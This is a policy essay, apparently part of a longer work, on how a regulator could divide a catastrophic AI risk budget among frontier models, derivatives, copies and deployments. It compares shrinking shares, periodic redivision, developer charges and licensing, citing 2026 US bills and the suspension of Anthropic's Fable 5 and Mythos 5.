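Statisticians use the same method when they test a series of hypotheses without knowing how many there will be. Each test may produce a false positive, a result that seems to show an effect where there is none. A researcher who accepts a 5% chance of any false positive in the whole series can use the formula above to divide that 5%, called alpha, among the tests. The first test then gets 3%, the tenth 0.03% and the hundredth 0.0003%. This is called alpha-spending, a term from clinical trials. In 1983, Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed a way to spread alpha over repeated looks at a trial's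 incoming results without fixing the number of looks in advance.

In alpha-investing, which Dean Foster and Robert Stine introduced in 2008, each test uses up some of the researcher's alpha and each discovery restores some, so a run of discoveries can allow many more tests at useful thresholds. The guarantee is weaker, however, because it limits roughly the proportion of discoveries that are false rather than the chance that any of them is false.

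Letting a regulator regain part of its catastrophic risk budget whenever a model turned out to be useful would be a bad policy, because the total risk it allowed would rise with the number of useful models. The regulator can safely reuse a share of the budget only when the source it was assigned to has stopped operating.

With shrinking shares, the regulator can divide the budget without knowing how many sources are still to come, so it no longer needs a list that stays valid. But every source has to register for a share, and someone who runs an altered model at home has no reason to do so.

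The method is also unfair to late entrants. The hundredth source would have to be 10,000 times as safe as the first, only because it arrived later. A statistician can test the most promising hypotheses first and collect more data for a late one, but an AI regulator receives models in the order developers finish them. Perversely, a company that spent an extra year making its model safer could lose most of its share of the risk budget to rivals that hurried.

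Trading would help somewhat. If late entrants could buy shares of the budget from early developers, the total would stay the same and the shares could go to the most useful sources. But the early developers would get a windfall, and a trade is safe only if someone can measure the risk being transferred. No existing test can distinguish a yearly risk of 1 in 164 million from one of 1 in a million.

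### Redividing the budget at intervals

A regulator could recount the sources periodically and divide the budget again each time, so that each list has to stay valid only until the next count. The satellite regulators' proposed meetings on total interference follow this idea, although the regulators have not yet agreed on how to calculate the total.

Redividing the budget more often keeps the permitted total closer to it. Suppose there are 100 frontier models in January, 37 more arrive over the year, and each newcomer gets the same share as the rest. By December the permitted total is 137% of the budget. If the regulator redivides every three months, the total reaches about 109% by the end of the first quarter. The regulator can prevent even this excess by basing each share on the number of models it expects at the next count, which means holding 27% of the budget in reserve with yearly counts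 but only about 8% with quarterly ones.

New Zealand's fisheries show why the regulator needs the power to cut existing shares. In 1986 the government gave fishing companies the right to catch a fixed number of tonnes. When scientists found that some stocks were smaller than they had thought, the government would have had to buy rights back to reduce the catch. In 1990 it turned the rights into percentages of a total that it sets for each stock, so lowering the total now reduces everyone's catch. Shares of an AI risk budget could also be percentages, but a new model would dilute the existing shares.

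A US bill described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down in certain emergencies. But redividing the budget would require the government to restrict models that had caused no emergency, only because other companies had released more models. Developers would resist that, and investors might hesitate to fund a model whose permitted use could shrink by a quarter within a year. Advance notice and a limit on the size of each cut would make the rule easier to accept, but the regulator would then need a larger reserve.

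Sources that nobody can withdraw are harder to budget for. Suppose ten models each have a share of 1 in 100,000, and another ten arrive. Dividing the same budget equally would give each of the twenty a share of 1 in 200,000. But if four of the original ten have public weights, their combined risk stays at 4 in 100,000. That leaves 6 in 100,000 for the other sixteen, or about 1 in 267,000 each.

If eight of the first ten models are open-weight, and so cannot be withdrawn, the other twelve models get 1 in 600,000 each. If all ten are open-weight, nothing is left for new models. In general, if K of the N sources cannot be withdrawn and their combined risk is L, each of the other sources gets (B − L)/(N − K), where B is the total budget.

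L can also rise, because a better scaffold or a new fine-tuning method could make old open-weight models more dangerous years after their release. If L exceeded B, the regulator could not get back within the budget even by restricting everything else. Redivision therefore works for hosted models and hosted deployments, but the regulator has to count all the future risk from public weights when they are released.

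### Charging the original developer

One option is to make the original developer's share of the budget cover every derivative, copy, scaffold and deployment of its model. Heron's developer would need a share large enough for the hospital, the chemical company and the stranger with a downloaded copy. The regulator would deal with a few dozen developers and would not have to name each source or decide which to count separately. Someone would be responsible for every entry on the list.

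A carbon tax can work like this when governments collect it from mines and wells instead of drivers and households. Gilbert Metcalf and David Weisbach estimated in 2009 that the United States could cover 80% of its greenhouse gas emissions by taxing fewer than 3,000 companies. The companies pass the cost on in their prices, so people who burn the fuel have a reason to use less of it even though they don't pay the tax directly.

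A carbon tax charged at the well is accurate because a fuel's carbon content is a physical property. A barrel of crude oil produces about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide whoever burns it, and it burns only once. But the risk from an AI model's weights depends on who runs them and with which tools and safeguards, and people can use the same weights any number of times. To estimate that risk in advance, the developer would have to forecast the behaviour of everyone who might ever use the model.

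The developer of a hosted model can control its deployments to keep their total risk within the forecast. Suppose its share of the risk budget is 1 in 100,000 a year and it expects each deployment to carry a risk of 1 in 100 million. It can then accept 1,000 deployments. If more customers apply, it can refuse them, tighten its filters or ask for a larger share. If it later learns that deployments are twice as dangerous as it thought, it can close half of them.

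Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it has none of these choices. It might expect 1,000 deployments but be unable to rule out 20,000. It would also have to assume that people will remove the model's refusals and that nobody will run its filters. If those safeguards had reduced the risk of each deployment by a factor of ten, the developer would now have to allow for 20 × 10 = 200 times as much risk, which would raise it from 1 in 100,000 a year to 1 in 500. That is 20 times a national budget of 1 in 10,000. These numbers are invented, but for any real model both factors would increase the risk the developer has to allow for.

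Such a charge would probably prevent companies from publishing the weights of very capable models. Supporters of open-weight AI would object, because open models let small firms adapt AI to their own needs and compete with large ones. Tech Policy Press accepts those benefits and calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but argues that this doesn't justify exempting them from requirements to reduce risk. A charge based on worst-case tests would fit that position, since a speech-recognition model or a small language model with no dangerous skills would pass the tests easily.

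A developer could also host a new model for a year before publishing its weights. During that year, the developer would learn how people tried to misuse the model, and software companies could fix the flaws that the model can find in their products. The evidence about misuse would still come from users who knew the developer could watch them.

American proposals differ on who should be responsible. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. This would place duties on the same few companies as an upstream charge would. But in a separate draft statute, Ball treats anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the fine-tuned version. A risk budget with that rule would divide responsibility for Heron's derivatives among thousands of people, many of them unknown.

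The July version of the *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), which Trahan has since revised, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and counts the original training run together with any fine-tuning or other substantial modification a developer applies to an earlier model. On a natural reading, any derivative of a model above the threshold would also be above it, however little compute the modification used. The EU's rule, by contrast, exempts nearly all modifications that use little compute. Counting inherited compute would bring more of the dangerous derivatives under the law, but regulators would still have to find the people who made them.

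Liability is a weaker form of the charge. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. But it pays only after the harm, and a catastrophe could cost far more than it owns, so liability gives it too little reason to avoid the worst outcomes. As described in the paper, the provision also concerns unintended actions, so it may not cover a person who deliberately uses a downloaded model to attack someone.

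Some descendants have an unclear parent. If someone merges Heron with a rival's model, charging both developers in full would count the risk twice, while splitting the charge requires judging which model contributed the dangerous skill. Double charging is the safer error, because it wastes part of the budget rather than exceeding it. Distilled and stolen models are harder cases, because the developer never chose to release them but its precautions partly determine how likely they are. A regulator could add an amount for theft to each developer's charge and make that amount smaller for developers with better security.

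### Closing the list by law

Under a licensing law, no source could legally operate without a share of the risk budget, and the regulator would stop granting shares when the budget was used up. Inspectors would no longer have to find every legal source, since operators would have to apply. New sources wouldn't make the list out of date, because they couldn't legally start until the regulator had added them.

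A government can quickly remove a hosted model. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it received the order at 5:21 p.m. and had to disable both models for all customers to comply.

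Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how access returned in steps. On June 26 the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5, the model with weaker safeguards, to selected American companies and agencies. It lifted the restrictions on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Fable 5 was available to the public again on July 1. The episode lasted less than three weeks.

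The intermediate step resembled a small closed list. In a letter quoted by Tech Policy Press, the Commerce Secretary dropped the licence requirement for "a list of specific entities" and for the foreign employees of those entities and of Anthropic. The government had named the parties that could use the model, and Anthropic could keep others out because Mythos 5 ran on servers the company controlled.

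It is less clear that the withdrawal reduced the total risk. Anthropic understood the government to be concerned about a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the technique had revealed only minor, previously known software flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and the government's letter gave no details that would let an outsider judge. Just Security also found it unclear why the order singled out Anthropic's models. If Anthropic was right, anyone who wanted that ability could have switched to a rival's model immediately. A regulator with a risk budget would have had to compare the models before deciding which to remove.

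Anthropic supports giving the government the power to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts.

The government already has something close to a licensing system, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A June 2 executive order asked companies to submit models voluntarily before release and stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing. But two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and launched it widely only after officials agreed in July.

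This system cannot support a risk budget in its present form. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that the voluntary framework covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks. The exact threshold is classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an open question. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the government's list is complete.

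Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service, and it has not become law. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, in which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model and independent organisations would do the checking. They consider the SAFE AI Act stronger. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal use and release, so it could cover experimental models that a release rule would miss. Most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

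Requiring approval does not by itself cap the total, because approving every model that meets a fixed standard has the same flaw as fixed shares. To enforce a risk budget, a law would also have to let the regulator refuse a model that meets the standard when the budget has no room left. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three main bills in Congress has such a limit. The SAFE AI Act comes closest. It would let the government require developers to limit the growth of their models' capabilities, and slower growth would make any reserve last longer.

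A limited number of approvals would also be very valuable, and officials could abuse their power to grant them. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could approve one company's model while holding back a competitor's, or give a political ally early access. It wants mandatory disclosure and court review. Those protections would matter even more under a fixed budget, where approving one company's model can mean refusing another's. An American law might also face a constitutional challenge if courts decided that publishing model weights is a form of speech.

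Licensing can do even less when a model's weights are public. Suppose 1,000 people run a dangerous open-weight model without permission. Of these, 950 are careful and each have a 1 in 100 million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The other 50 are reckless, and for each of them the chance is 1 in a million. A ban that persuades all the careful operators to stop removes 95% of the operators but only 16% of the risk. The reckless 50 still use half of an annual risk budget of 1 in 10,000. The regulator would therefore have to reserve part of the budget for people who break the law, even though the law bans sources of risk that aren't on the list.

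Another limit is that US rules can do little about models developed in other countries. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said the US framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two leading Chinese open-weight models. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that month that American officials were considering whether to extend the framework to open-weight models. An extension could require American developers to seek review before publishing weights, but Chinese companies would have little reason to take part in a voluntary review. Even a binding American law could only stop American firms from hosting or selling the Chinese models, and people abroad could still download them.

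Chatham House adds that controls on valuable technology never fully prevent its spread, and that restrictions just before release do not slow development. It also points out that the June order cut off security teams in allied countries that used the models for defence. Open-weight models are about three months behind the best hosted ones, so withdrawing a hosted model gives defenders some time, provided they can still use it.

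Licensing could still reach many of the more dangerous sources if it covered the companies people depend on to run and share models. Cloud firms could refuse to run unlicensed models, and sites such as Hugging Face could require proof of approval before hosting a very capable model. An agreement between the countries with the leading developers would do more than any national law, because there are far fewer copies of a model to find if nobody publishes its weights anywhere.

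### The five methods and the five kinds of source

The usefulness of each method depends mostly on whether a company still controls access to the model:

| Method | Frontier models | Derivatives | Copies | Scaffolds | Deployments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve | Useful until growth exhausts it | Size is mostly a guess for private ones | Size is a guess once weights are public | Must allow for scaffolds nobody has invented yet | Accounts help set the size for hosted ones; a guess for self-run ones |
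| Shrinking shares | Total holds, but late models get almost nothing | Too many; shares too small to test | Holders have no reason to register | No clear order of arrival | Possible for hosted ones, with shares too small to test |
| Periodic redivision | Works for hosted models | Works only while a company hosts them | Fails for public weights | Can reflect new scaffolds, but only in hosted deployments | Works where the developer can cut off access |
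| Charging the original developer | Works well, since developers are few | Manageable if hosted; otherwise needs a limit before release | Same as for derivatives, plus an amount for theft | Developer must predict future improvements | Developer can limit hosted ones but must forecast self-run ones |
| Closing the list by law | Works within one country, if the law covers internal models | Reaches companies and public sites, not private makers | Reaches cloud firms, not home computers | Hard to enforce, since anyone can write one | Works for hosted ones; weak for self-run ones |
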